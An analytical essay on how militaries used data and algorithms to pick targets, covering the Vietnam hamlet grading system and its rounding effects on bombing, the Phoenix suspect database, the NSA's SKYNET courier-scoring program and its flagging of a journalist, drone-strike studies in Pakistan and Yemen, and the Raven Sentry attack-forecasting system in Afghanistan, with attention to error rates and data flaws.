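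The Army hired a research company to check these grades. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) compared them with ratings from residents, hamlet chiefs and the team's own analysts. They found that the grades tracked security trends reasonably well and that advisers were not inflating them. But they found some of the underlying indicators questionable for judging a single hamlet. They also warned that agreement between observers does not prove the observers are right, and that validity was "impossible to prove" without an independent measure of the truth.

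The government then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version, which came into use in July 1969. According to Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions, together with South Vietnamese officials who visited the hamlets and interviewed residents. The questions, some of which are in the paper's online appendix, were fairly concrete and covered how often armed insurgents had entered the hamlet that month, how often the village chief visited, and whether the market sold bicycle tyres and kerosene. The advisers collected no answers for the hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, about 3% of the total.

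The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups called submodels. For each submodel, the program started with the five grades equally likely and used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities after each answer. If an answer was three times as common in D hamlets as in B hamlets, it tripled the odds of D relative to B. The program then scored the grades from 5 for A down to 1 for E, averaged these scores weighted by the grades' probabilities, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. Finally, it used fixed tables to combine the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one overall grade remained.

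To apply Bayes's rule, the designers needed to know how common each answer was in hamlets of each grade. No one had a list of hamlets whose true condition was known, so for at least one submodel the designers asked officers in the field for estimates. In the survey, they told the officers, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor." The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest, so the program's calculations relied largely on guesses.

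Computing power was also scarce. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary for the economics site VoxEU that the mainframe did not save or print the unrounded scores, so planners saw only the rounded ones.

### A natural experiment created by rounding

Suppose that two hamlets have identical scores on 18 submodels and differ very slightly on the last one. The program calculates these probabilities for each grade:

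| | A | B | C | D | E | Score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet 1 | 10% | 45% | 30% | 14% | 1% | 3.49 | 3 (C) |
| Hamlet 2 | 10% | 46% | 30% | 13% | 1% | 3.51 | 4 (B) |

The hamlets differ by one percentage point of probability, and B is the most likely grade for both, but Hamlet 1 gets a C and Hamlet 2 gets a B. Tables that combined two scores averaged them and rounded down. If both hamlets scored 4 on the submodel paired with this one, Hamlet 1 would get a 3 for the pair and Hamlet 2 would get a 4. If that gap remained after the other tables were applied, planners would see Hamlet 1 rated C and Hamlet 2 rated B.

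The grade mattered because planners often had little other information. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign a flight, but the military cut this process back as the bombing grew. Besides the grade, planners considered enemy movements and the safety of friendly troops.

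Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores. They found the probability tables among uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers were on computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with those just above one, using data on about 12,000 hamlets from 1970 to 1972.

The two groups had been very similar before the program graded them, including in how often they were bombed. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold, compared with an average of 28%. The difference appeared at three of the four thresholds. The monthly chance of a strike was about 25% for the lowest B hamlets and 30% for the highest C hamlets. There was no jump at the threshold between C and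 D, a score of 2.5, where the chance was about 50% on both sides.

The grade probably caused the extra bombing. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them, and hamlets below the thresholds were not bombed more. Local officials never saw the scores, so they were unlikely to have manipulated them. The grade also did not affect the number of ground troops, militia or aid teams in the next quarter, so later differences between hamlets probably came from the bombing.

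### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin used the extra bombing below the thresholds to estimate the effects of bombing over the rest of the American war. The table compares no bombing with an average amount, which meant strikes in 26% of months.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
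| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Primary school within reach | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

These effects are large, but their size is much less certain than their direction. Being just below a threshold raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points, so the estimates scale up the observed differences about sixfold. For guerrilla squads, the difference at the threshold was about 4 or 5 points, and the 95% interval around the scaled-up figure runs from roughly 5 to 49 points. The effect on attacks falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

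Guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase in squads suggests that bombing led more residents to join, and that the Viet Cong did not simply move existing units around. Interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors suggest that grievances against the government were one reason people joined. Volunteers reported more of them than draftees did, and common grievances included the killing of a relative by government forces. Bombing may also have made residents less willing to inform, as the theory tested in Iraq would predict, but the study has no data on tips.

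The system also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. A planner who saw the scores fall could easily have concluded that the hamlet needed more bombing, even though bombing had partly caused the decline.

American strategists had expected heavy bombing to deter villages from helping the Viet Cong, and aircraft dropped leaflets to make the connection clear. One that Dell and Querubin reproduce read, "Your village was bombed because you gave food to the Viet Cong," and offered safety to those who cooperated. But near a threshold, whether a hamlet was bombed depended partly on a rounding rule that residents knew nothing about. That gave them little reason to obey, as Kalyvas argued of indiscriminate violence. The bombing did not seem to deter neighbouring villages either. Dell and Querubin found little effect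 on them, and any effect tended to be in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets.

Many of these outcomes come from the same questionnaires that produced the grades, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity in them to justify the bombing. But other sources show similar results. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Military records show that American troops later launched more attacks near the more heavily bombed hamlets.

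The finding may not apply to every war. In a 2009 study of Chechnya, Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled. The Vietnam finding also provides little evidence about strikes based on good intelligence. Planners who knew of an important target would have bombed it whatever the hamlet's grade, so those strikes don't affect the estimates.

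The experiment also does not measure how accurate the grades were. It relies on hamlets on either side of a threshold being nearly alike, so it cannot show whether D hamlets were more dangerous than B hamlets. However, Dell and Querubin report that large changes in the score were strongly correlated with changes in security, which suggests that the score contained some real information.

Even perfect scores would not have separated insurgents from civilians, because the system graded hamlets, not people. Advisers estimated that, on average, only about 3% of households had a member taking part in the Viet Cong's non-military activities. The share was presumably higher in the worst hamlets, but bombs could not be aimed precisely enough to hit those households and spare their neighbours. Half of the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The number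 of civilians who died because of the grades is unknown, since the study measures how often strikes landed near homes and the military's count of enemy dead included many civilians.

### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting on the ground. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the region next to it. Small units of Marines lived in villages, worked with local militias, and helped build schools and clinics. The Army relied more on large raids and heavy firepower. The historian Austin Long found that when the Army replaced a Marine division in several districts in 1967, 88% of the artillery rounds the Army fired there had no specific target, and people became refugees five times as fast as before.

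The comparison covers 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the two regions. Before the Marines arrived, Viet Cong attacks were about equally common on both sides. Afterwards, attacks on hamlets were less common on the Marines' side, and armed Viet Cong were less likely to be present there, by an estimated 56 percentage points. That difference is surprisingly large given that the average was only 32%. The Viet Cong's political organisation, however, was about equally active on both sides. The Marines may have kept fighters away without removing the people who recruited and taxed for them.

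Residents of the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. These survey results are weaker evidence because Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometres from the boundary, which may have differed in other respects. Interviewers had visited only 13 hamlets within 25 kilometres of it.

The Marines' results are consistent with Lyall and Wilson's argument that soldiers learn more when they live among residents. But the Marines also protected residents, provided services and used less firepower, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. Soldiers in the two forces had similar scores on aptitude tests, though Marine officers could spend longer in combat posts. The comparison also cannot show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

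### A database of suspects

The government also kept records on individuals. From 1968 to 1972, the Phoenix Program coordinated South Vietnamese police, militias and soldiers, with American advisers, to find members of the Viet Cong's political organisation. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyses the program's national database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972. It lists 73,712 suspects, with up to 45 facts about each. By the end of that period, the government had recorded 49,756 of them as "neutralized". Of these, 45% had been captured, 31% had been killed and 24% had defected.

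An army might now use data like this to train a program to score people. About a third of the neutralized suspects had been identified by an agent or informer, 23% by a confession and 9% by captured documents. More than half of the confessions came from defectors, so they were not necessarily coerced. Even in this large, computerised effort, people supplied much more of the identifying information than documents did.

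Douglass found that the database mixed two kinds of record. Clerks had created 25,638 records from intelligence files on suspects who were still at large, and the other 48,074 only after someone had been killed or captured or had defected. Each kind had its own form with different fields, and the surviving guide to the database does not explain the difference. Douglass discovered it partly by using machine learning to group records by which fields were blank.

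The blanks had already misled other researchers. In 2007, Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the database to test whether the government was more likely to catch suspects when it had strong evidence against them. They found that suspects "confirmed" by three sources or one irrefutable source were much less likely to be neutralized, which would have meant that guilty people were safer than innocent ones. But the form for neutralized suspects did not record confirmation, and when archivists or technicians converted the old files, the blanks became "No." All 48,074 neutralized suspects on that form therefore appeared to be unconfirmed.

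A program trained on the same data could make the same mistake. If its task were to predict which suspects the government would catch, it could appear very accurate just by learning which form a clerk had used. The clerk filled in that form after the person was caught, so the program would be useless for finding anyone.

The records also depend on who reported to the database. Regional and village militias and the Special Police accounted for two-thirds of the recorded killings and captures. American and allied conventional forces recorded few, probably because they had their own reporting systems and mostly fought larger battles. City police may have appeared to make more arrests partly because they kept better records. A program trained on the database could therefore mistake places with better reporting for places with more insurgents.

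Douglass concludes that the government did track many people with verifiable links to the insurgency. Suspects in the database with similar jobs in the Viet Cong tended to have similar characteristics and fates, which would be unlikely if officials had invented the entries at random. But about half of the neutralized suspects had not been on any list beforehand, and some may have been people killed in battle whom the program later claimed as successes. The database contains only suspects, with no comparison group of confirmed civilians, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the false positive rate of the system that produced it.

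## Pakistan and Yemen: phone records and drone strikes

The United States began using armed drones against al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan in 2004. In Yemen it carried out a single strike in 2002 and regular strikes from 2009. It had few soldiers in either country, and they did not patrol villages on foot as the 101st Airborne had done in northern Iraq. American agencies instead looked for targets using intercepted communications, drone video and information from the Pakistani and Yemeni governments. The two campaigns therefore give some idea of how far technology can replace the tips that soldiers get from residents.

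### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored Pakistani phone users by how closely their phone metadata resembled that of known al-Qaeda couriers. Most public information about it comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which NSA analysts describe an experiment with the program.

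Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by courier, so a courier could lead the NSA to a leader. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA found Osama bin Laden this way, partly by studying a courier's calling patterns.

The analysts searched about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They summarised each phone's records in 80 features, such as the number of cell towers it had used. A second presentation lists behaviour that interested the agency, including overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls. The analysts wanted to find strangers who used their phones as couriers did, so they deliberately avoided the usual method of starting with a known suspect and seeing whom he calls.

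They knew of only seven phones that belonged to couriers. To test the program, they trained it on six of them and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones. They repeated this seven times, leaving out a different phone each time, and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

They first scored every phone by its distance from the average of the couriers' features, but this worked badly. They then used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and it learns those questions from a random part of the data. A phone's score is the trees' combined vote.

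Finally, the analysts added more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier," taking the mobile numbers from those reports, and keeping the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The results table in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's copy of the slides (2015) gives each method's false positive rate when it found half of the couriers (50% recall). The last column below applies those rates to all 55 million phones.

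| Method | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Some press coverage put the last figure at 15,000, which comes from applying the rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA searched.

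The precision of these lists depends on how many couriers there were, and the slides give no estimate. The next table calculates the precision for three hypothetical numbers of couriers.

| Couriers among the 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's senior leaders are unlikely to have employed thousands of couriers, so the first row is probably the most realistic. In that case, even the best version of the program would have flagged about 89 phones for each courier it found. That is far better than choosing phones at random, which would find one courier for every 550,000 phones, but almost none of the flagged phones would have belonged to couriers.

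### How far to trust the error rates

These calculations assume that the NSA's error rates are accurate, but the test was too small to establish that. It included only seven couriers, so finding half of them means finding three or four. A program that found four of the seven might find anywhere from about 18% to 90% of all couriers, even if the seven were typical. A false positive rate of 0.008% among 100,000 random phones means the program wrongly flagged eight. With another random sample, it might easily have flagged four or fourteen.

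The extra examples may also have made the program look better at finding couriers than it was. The analysts kept only the numbers whose owners travelled in ways that already looked suspicious, so the training data would have excluded a courier who rarely travelled. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA had too little training data, the data were unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

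The analysts also measured success by counting how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked," meaning that the NSA had them under surveillance. They found 21, compared with an average of 0.64 for 500 phones chosen at random. They wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track." The result suggests that the program found people who interested the NSA, but those people were not necessarily couriers. If the random figure comes from the same 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring around 70,000 of them. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist."

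A third measure was how high the missing couriers ranked among all the phones in the test. The analysts averaged one divided by each courier's position, so first place counted as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The version of the program with the lowest false positive rate scored 1/14. A single courier in second place would produce that average even if the other six ranked thousands of places lower.

### The journalist Ahmad Zaidan

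The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. One slide shows his photograph and terrorism watch list number, lists him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and names his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan's reporting explains the resemblance. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda for years. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another recording at his office gate. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism (CPJ 2015).

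Whether this was a mistake depends on what the program was for. If the NSA wanted people who might lead it to al-Qaeda's leaders, a reporter who met them was a useful result. If it wanted members of al-Qaeda, the result was probably wrong, and more phone records of the same kind would not have corrected it. A reporter and a courier may make the same trip and call the same people for different reasons, and metadata does not record those reasons.

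Letters from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad were better evidence about Zaidan. In them, al-Qaeda treated him as a journalist it felt comfortable with. Bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary and to stay out of the details of how it was made. American forces had seized the letters in May 2011, a year before the date on the slides, but the analysts who wrote the slides may never have seen the letters.

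Zaidan already had a watch-list number when SKYNET ranked him, though the slides do not explain why he was on the list. His score may have seemed to confirm the existing suspicion. An analyst could easily have treated the watch list and the score as independent evidence, when both may have reflected the same meetings with militants. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said he feared for his safety: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

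### Whether the scores led to strikes

No public evidence shows that SKYNET's scores alone triggered a drone strike. The slides describe an experiment with preliminary results, and killing a courier would have meant losing a lead. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a summary of the second presentation, lists "analytic triage" as the last of three stages of work, which suggests that analysts reviewed the results before anyone acted on them. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information.

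Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata," and other documents from Snowden show that the United States often identified drone targets partly through their phones. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says that programs such as SKYNET were probably one of several sources that informed human decisions. On that view, a computer choosing the targets is less of a danger than officials trusting a score too much, particularly where they have few informers who could contradict it.

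The law left them some room to do so. Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the conduct of war that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Defense Department's legal manual at the time denied that any such duty existed and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Whether someone is a lawful target depends largely on what the person has done. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspicious network, which is roughly what a program like SKYNET measures, is not enough by itself.

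### Constant surveillance in Waziristan

Waziristan, a mountainous region on the Afghan border, was the centre of the drone campaign in Pakistan and provides the strongest case that technology can overcome the information problem. Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, attributes success in such campaigns to two capabilities, "legibility" and "speed of exploitation." Legibility is detailed knowledge of the population an armed group hides among. Speed matters because militants keep moving, so most leads soon go out of date.

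From 2008 the United States brought in a large fleet of drones and other surveillance equipment to watch Waziristan. It intercepted communications on a large scale and built up records of people's daily routines in the areas it was watching. It also flew armed drones from nearby bases, and officials had enough authority over targeting to act quickly.

In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir uses interviews and data on violence to summarise the effects of drone strikes on al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban. Both groups lost bases, had more and more desertions, and split politically. The strikes killed leaders and specialists, but much of the damage came from fear of them. Fighters cut back on ordinary movement and communication. They also suspected one another of spying for the drone campaign, which made it harder to absorb new recruits.

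Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, found that insurgent violence fell during the drone program, with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. In the year before the program, the affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. The people and equipment lost in the strikes could not fully explain a drop this large, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fighters' efforts to avoid becoming the next target.

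If this is right, an army can weaken insurgents without winning over the residents. Mir found no tangible increase in local recruitment, even though the strikes harmed civilians. Surviving mid-level members of the two groups described desertions and shortages of men rather than an influx of angry volunteers. Civilian deaths may still have discouraged tips, as they seem to have done in Iraq, but losing tips would do less damage to an army that could find insurgents without them.

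But the CIA also had extensive covert help from Pakistani intelligence, which Mir considers essential to locating targets regularly. A Pakistani officer who knew the local tribes and families could supply some of what the 101st Airborne had learned on foot. Fighters also suspected spies, which suggests they thought informers were guiding the drones. The campaign is therefore good evidence that surveillance works well with a capable local partner, but weaker evidence that it can replace one.

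The decline may have other explanations. Pakistan's army also fought the same groups on the ground, and Mir credits it with consolidating the strikes' gains. The interviews may miss people who joined because of the strikes, since recruits who soon died or moved elsewhere could not be reached. Most importantly, none of this evidence measures how often the strikes hit the right person. Inaccurate strikes might also frighten fighters, so a fall in attacks does not prove that the intelligence was good.

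### What it costs insurgents to hide

Surveillance can reduce violence even when it fails to identify anyone, because the precautions that make fighters harder to find also make it harder for them to fight. Fighters who believe their phones are tracked can stop using them, or change SIM cards often and keep calls short. They can also send messages by hand, travel less and avoid meeting in groups. A commander who relies on couriers may wait days for an answer that would have taken a minute by phone, and fighters who cannot gather have trouble training or planning a large attack.

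Bin Laden's letters show that he worried even about interviews, which al-Qaeda wanted for publicity. In May 2010 he wrote that he did not think the Americans had managed to kill anyone by watching Zaidan. But he warned his deputies that satellites might be following journalists without their knowledge, or that someone might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting.

Some precautions also leave traces. Changing SIM cards often and only receiving calls are sensible ways to avoid attention, but the NSA listed both as suspicious behaviour. Using couriers was also a way to avoid electronic surveillance, but the couriers still carried phones, and SKYNET looked for those phones.

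This puts insurgents in a difficult position, but it also creates a problem for machine learning, because less of a group's activity appears in the data as the group becomes more careful. The phones still in use belong to civilians and the group's least careful members, and examples from past years may no longer resemble the people the army most wants to find. A disciplined group may be able to hide preparations for a major attack, as Hamas did before October 2023. An army that sees fewer suspicious calls cannot easily tell whether its enemy has become weaker or more careful.

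Kalyvas's argument about deterrence concerned residents, but in Waziristan it was mainly the fighters who changed their behaviour, because they believed the drones could find them. That belief presumably lasts only as long as the drones keep flying. Mir accepts that strikes cannot remove a group's ideological appeal and that a local government has to take control of the territory afterwards.

### Whether drone strikes reduced violence

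Other researchers disagree about how drone strikes affected later attacks in Pakistan. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) lists six studies that found little sign of a violent backlash or increased support for militants, and three that found a short-term rise in violence or a spread of violence as militant leaders lost control.

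*The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) used data from 2007 to 2011 and found that after strikes, militant attacks became less frequent and less deadly, and militants killed fewer tribal elders. The findings did not suggest long-term effects, and the data could not show whether strikes increased recruitment. The strikes may not have caused the decline, because the CIA did not choose their timing at random and attacks may fall on their own after the kind of violent week that prompts a strike.

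Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, avoided this problem by comparing strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that targeted one and missed. Both kinds of strike had the same aim, and whether the leader died depended largely on luck. Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, and in those months it ranged from about 48% to 70%. Rigterink argues that new leaders struggle to control their followers, who then carry out attacks that the old leader would have forbidden or postponed.

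Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the Wind*, used wind to estimate the effects of drone strikes. Strong winds make drones harder to fly, so wind partly determines the days on which strikes take place, but it should have little to do with whether militants were already planning an attack. The paper found that strikes led to more terrorist attacks in Pakistan in the short term, as well as more negative newspaper coverage of the United States and more anti-American protests. The method fails if wind affects attacks by some other route, for example by grounding the Pakistani army's helicopters.

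| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Tribal districts in weeks with more and fewer strikes | Fewer and less deadly attacks |
| Mir and Moore | The affected area before and during the whole drone program | 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month |
| Rigterink | Groups whose leader a strike killed and groups whose leader it missed | More attacks by groups that lost a leader |
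| Mahmood and Jetter | Days on which the wind made strikes more and less likely | More attacks across Pakistan soon afterwards |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different effects. Mir and Moore estimate the effect of living under drones for months, including the fear between strikes. Rigterink compares groups whose leaders were killed with groups whose leaders survived a near miss. Both were under the same drones, so the comparison leaves out that fear. Constant surveillance could have reduced violence in Waziristan overall, even if killing a leader made his group more violent than it would otherwise have been. The area studied also matters, because militants who could no longer operate in Waziristan might have attacked cities elsewhere, which would look like a success in a study of the tribal areas but a failure in a study of the whole country.

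Johnston and Sarbahi's finding is harder to reconcile with Mahmood and Jetter's, since both concern the period soon after a strike. Using wind gives better evidence of cause and effect if its one assumption holds, so there is some reason to take the rise in attacks seriously. But this method mainly measures the effect of strikes that officials would carry out on a calm day and postpone on a windy one, and it cannot show how violent Pakistan would have been without a drone program.

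Rigterink's finding also suggests a limit to what better identification can achieve. A program that located every leader correctly would solve the information problem for those strikes, but killing the leaders might still lead to more attacks for several months.

### Civilian harm and opinion in Pakistan

Independent estimates indicate that American drone strikes in several countries have killed at least hundreds of civilians since 2001. The total is uncertain because the United States disclosed little, and nobody outside the government can reliably tell how many of these civilians were mistaken for targets and how many were killed in strikes aimed at someone else.

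In 2013 President Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require near certainty that no civilians would die. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes the rule as a response to growing criticism of civilian casualties. Officials could comply without getting better at recognising militants, for example by waiting until a correctly identified man had left his family's house.

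The evidence on Pakistani opinion of drone strikes is thin and mixed. Johnston and Sarbahi describe the strikes as unpopular, but Bertolotti and colleagues cite research in which some civilians preferred drones to ground operations by Pakistan's army. Those civilians did not necessarily support either. National polls generally left out the tribal areas, where most of the strikes took place, and researchers who interviewed people from those areas could not draw random samples. Residents also had reason to be careful about what they told strangers, because militants were looking for spies.

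*Hidden Costs of Precision* (2026), an Irregular Warfare Initiative article by Bertolotti and his co-authors, notes that the reputation of drones strongly influences Pakistanis' attitudes to counterterrorism, even when militant propaganda has misinformed them. More accurate targeting might therefore do little for public opinion if people do not hear about it or do not believe it. None of these studies measures whether residents gave more or fewer tips after a strike, a question raised by the Iraqi research.

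### Yemen: how civilians moved after a strike

Mir's explanation for success in Waziristan also accounts for the poorer results in Yemen. Until 2013, American forces did not keep the targeted regions under continuous aerial surveillance, the Yemeni state could offer little help, and targeting rules were strict. The United States had the same armed drones but knew less about the population and was slower to act on what it learned. However, comparing two countries with such different governments and armed groups cannot prove the explanation.

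The best measurements of how strikes affect the civilians who survive them also come from Yemen. Bertolotti and colleagues used the same kind of metadata as SKYNET. They obtained records of more than 12 billion calls and texts from one of the country's main phone companies. The records ran from January 2010 to October 2012 and covered about 6 million subscribers, a number equal to nearly half of Yemen's adult population.

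The researchers studied 74 strikes and had to leave out 34 others in rural areas with no phone coverage. They counted as exposed any subscriber who made a call within 15 miles of a strike, though the explosion was dangerous only within about 65 feet. About 85,000 subscribers met this definition. The researchers tracked the cell towers each one used before and after the strike, and compared each day's movements with those of two days earlier.

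On the day of a strike, exposed people moved 24% farther than usual, or about 6.5 kilometres. Three weeks later, they still moved about 2.5 kilometres a day more than before the strike. About 5% of them, some 4,500 people, left the area within 24 hours and stayed away for at least a day. Half of those who left were home within five days, but over 20% were still away after 30 days.

Nearly all of the people who left were probably civilians. The strikes targeted about 390 militants, but more than 1,000 subscribers stayed away for over a month. Of those who left, 97% went to areas the government held, whereas defeated al-Qaeda fighters usually fled towards their own strongholds. The real number of people who left was probably higher, since the data cover only one company's customers and exclude anyone without a phone.

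About 90% of the strikes caused no reported civilian deaths, so accurate strikes also drove people from their homes. A strike that killed ten civilians led to about 41 more people staying away from home for a month than a strike that killed none.

News of strikes spread quickly. Within an hour, the number of calls from the surrounding area doubled, and within 80 minutes a further 84,000 subscribers had received a call from someone near a strike. People could therefore form an opinion about the United States without seeing the explosion.

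The researchers also looked at five other violent events, including bombings and a factory explosion. On average, 1.7% of people nearby left, and none stayed away for more than 30 days. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that drones frighten people more because they may return without warning, much as they frightened fighters in Waziristan. This comparison is less convincing than the main result. It relies on only five events, three of which increased daily movement by a larger percentage than drone strikes did. Several were also attacks on government buildings, and people living near a police academy may not expect the next attack to hit their homes.

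Strikes peaked in 2012, while the Yemeni army was fighting to recapture territory from al-Qaeda, so fear of the ground war may also be part of the reason some people stayed away for a month. But the strikes probably caused the sudden departures, because people did not begin to move more beforehand, and the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations.

Flight on this scale could also make insurgents harder to identify. Programs like SKYNET use behaviour such as overnight trips, long journeys and bursts of calls to identify suspects, and a strike causes thousands of civilians to do the same things at once. Nobody has tested how much this affects such a program, but a model trained on data from quiet weeks might well produce more false positives after a strike.

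The study does not measure whether Yemenis became less willing to help the government or the United States. In the most recent Arab Barometer poll in Yemen, from 2018 or 2019, 93% of respondents said that American foreign policy was bad for the country, and 84% called attacks on the United States a "logical consequence" of its actions in the region. Attitudes had remained negative even when stricter rules reduced the rate of civilian deaths from drones. But by the time of the poll, the United States had also supported a Saudi-led bombing campaign in Yemen for several years. That campaign killed far more civilians than the drones did, so the poll is weak evidence about the effect of drones.

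## Afghanistan: forecasting attacks and misreading behaviour

American troops fought the Taliban in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021. As their numbers fell in the last two years of the war, the intelligence staff in Kabul had fewer patrols, bases and Afghan contacts to warn it of attacks. It tried to make up for some of this loss with a machine learning system called Raven Sentry, which estimated where and when insurgents would attack, whereas SKYNET scored people.

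### Raven Sentry

Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described the project in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. A small team of officers worked on it with commercial engineers from 2019. They gave the program records of past attacks, some from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s, and unclassified information that might help to predict new ones, including the weather, calendar dates, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Even the oldest records had some value, because the roads and mountains had not changed and insurgents tended to gather in the same places before attacking the same towns.

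The program looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks and estimated the risk to provincial and district centres. When the risk was high enough, it issued a warning. Analysts then examined the area using other intelligence and decided whether the threat was real.

According to Spahr, whose office built the system, it was about 70% accurate by October 2020, roughly as good as human analysts but much faster. It shut down when American forces left in August 2021, which left less than a year to improve its accuracy.

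### What 70% accuracy could mean

The figure is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate or a comparison with a simpler forecast. Suppose a program forecasts each day for 30 days whether insurgents will attack each of 100 towns. It makes 3,000 forecasts, and attacks occur in 60 of those cases. "70% accurate" could then describe three very different programs.

| What the 70% measures | Result in the example | What it leaves out |
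|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were correct | 2,100 of 3,000 | A program that never gave a warning would get 2,940 right |
| Attacks that followed a warning (recall) | 42 of 60 | The number of false alarms |
| Warnings that an attack followed (precision) | 7 of every 10 | The number of attacks that came without warning |

If 70% is the recall, the forecasts could be excellent or useless, depending on how many false alarms came with them. With false alarms on 1% of the quiet days, the program would give about 71 warnings, and 42 of them would be right. With false alarms on 10% of the quiet days, it would give about 336 warnings, and still only 42 would be right. Warnings issued at random on 70% of all days would also catch about 42 attacks.

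A precision of 70% would be much more impressive, since attacks occur on only 2% of the days in this example. But a program could reach it by giving only ten warnings in a month and missing 53 of the 60 attacks. Precision also depends on how much time and territory each warning covers. In a province with a 10% chance of an attack each day, the chance of at least one attack in twelve days is about 72%. Someone without a computer could therefore be right about 70% of the time by predicting an attack in every twelve-day period.

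A fair test would therefore compare the program with a simple rule, such as expecting attacks wherever they happened last week. That rule can be hard to beat, because attacks often recur in the same places, as they did in Iraq. Machine learning would be most valuable where the rule fails, such as in predicting an attack on a town that has been quiet for months.

Even a fair test might underrate a good program. If a warning leads the army to send reinforcements and the insurgents call off their attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

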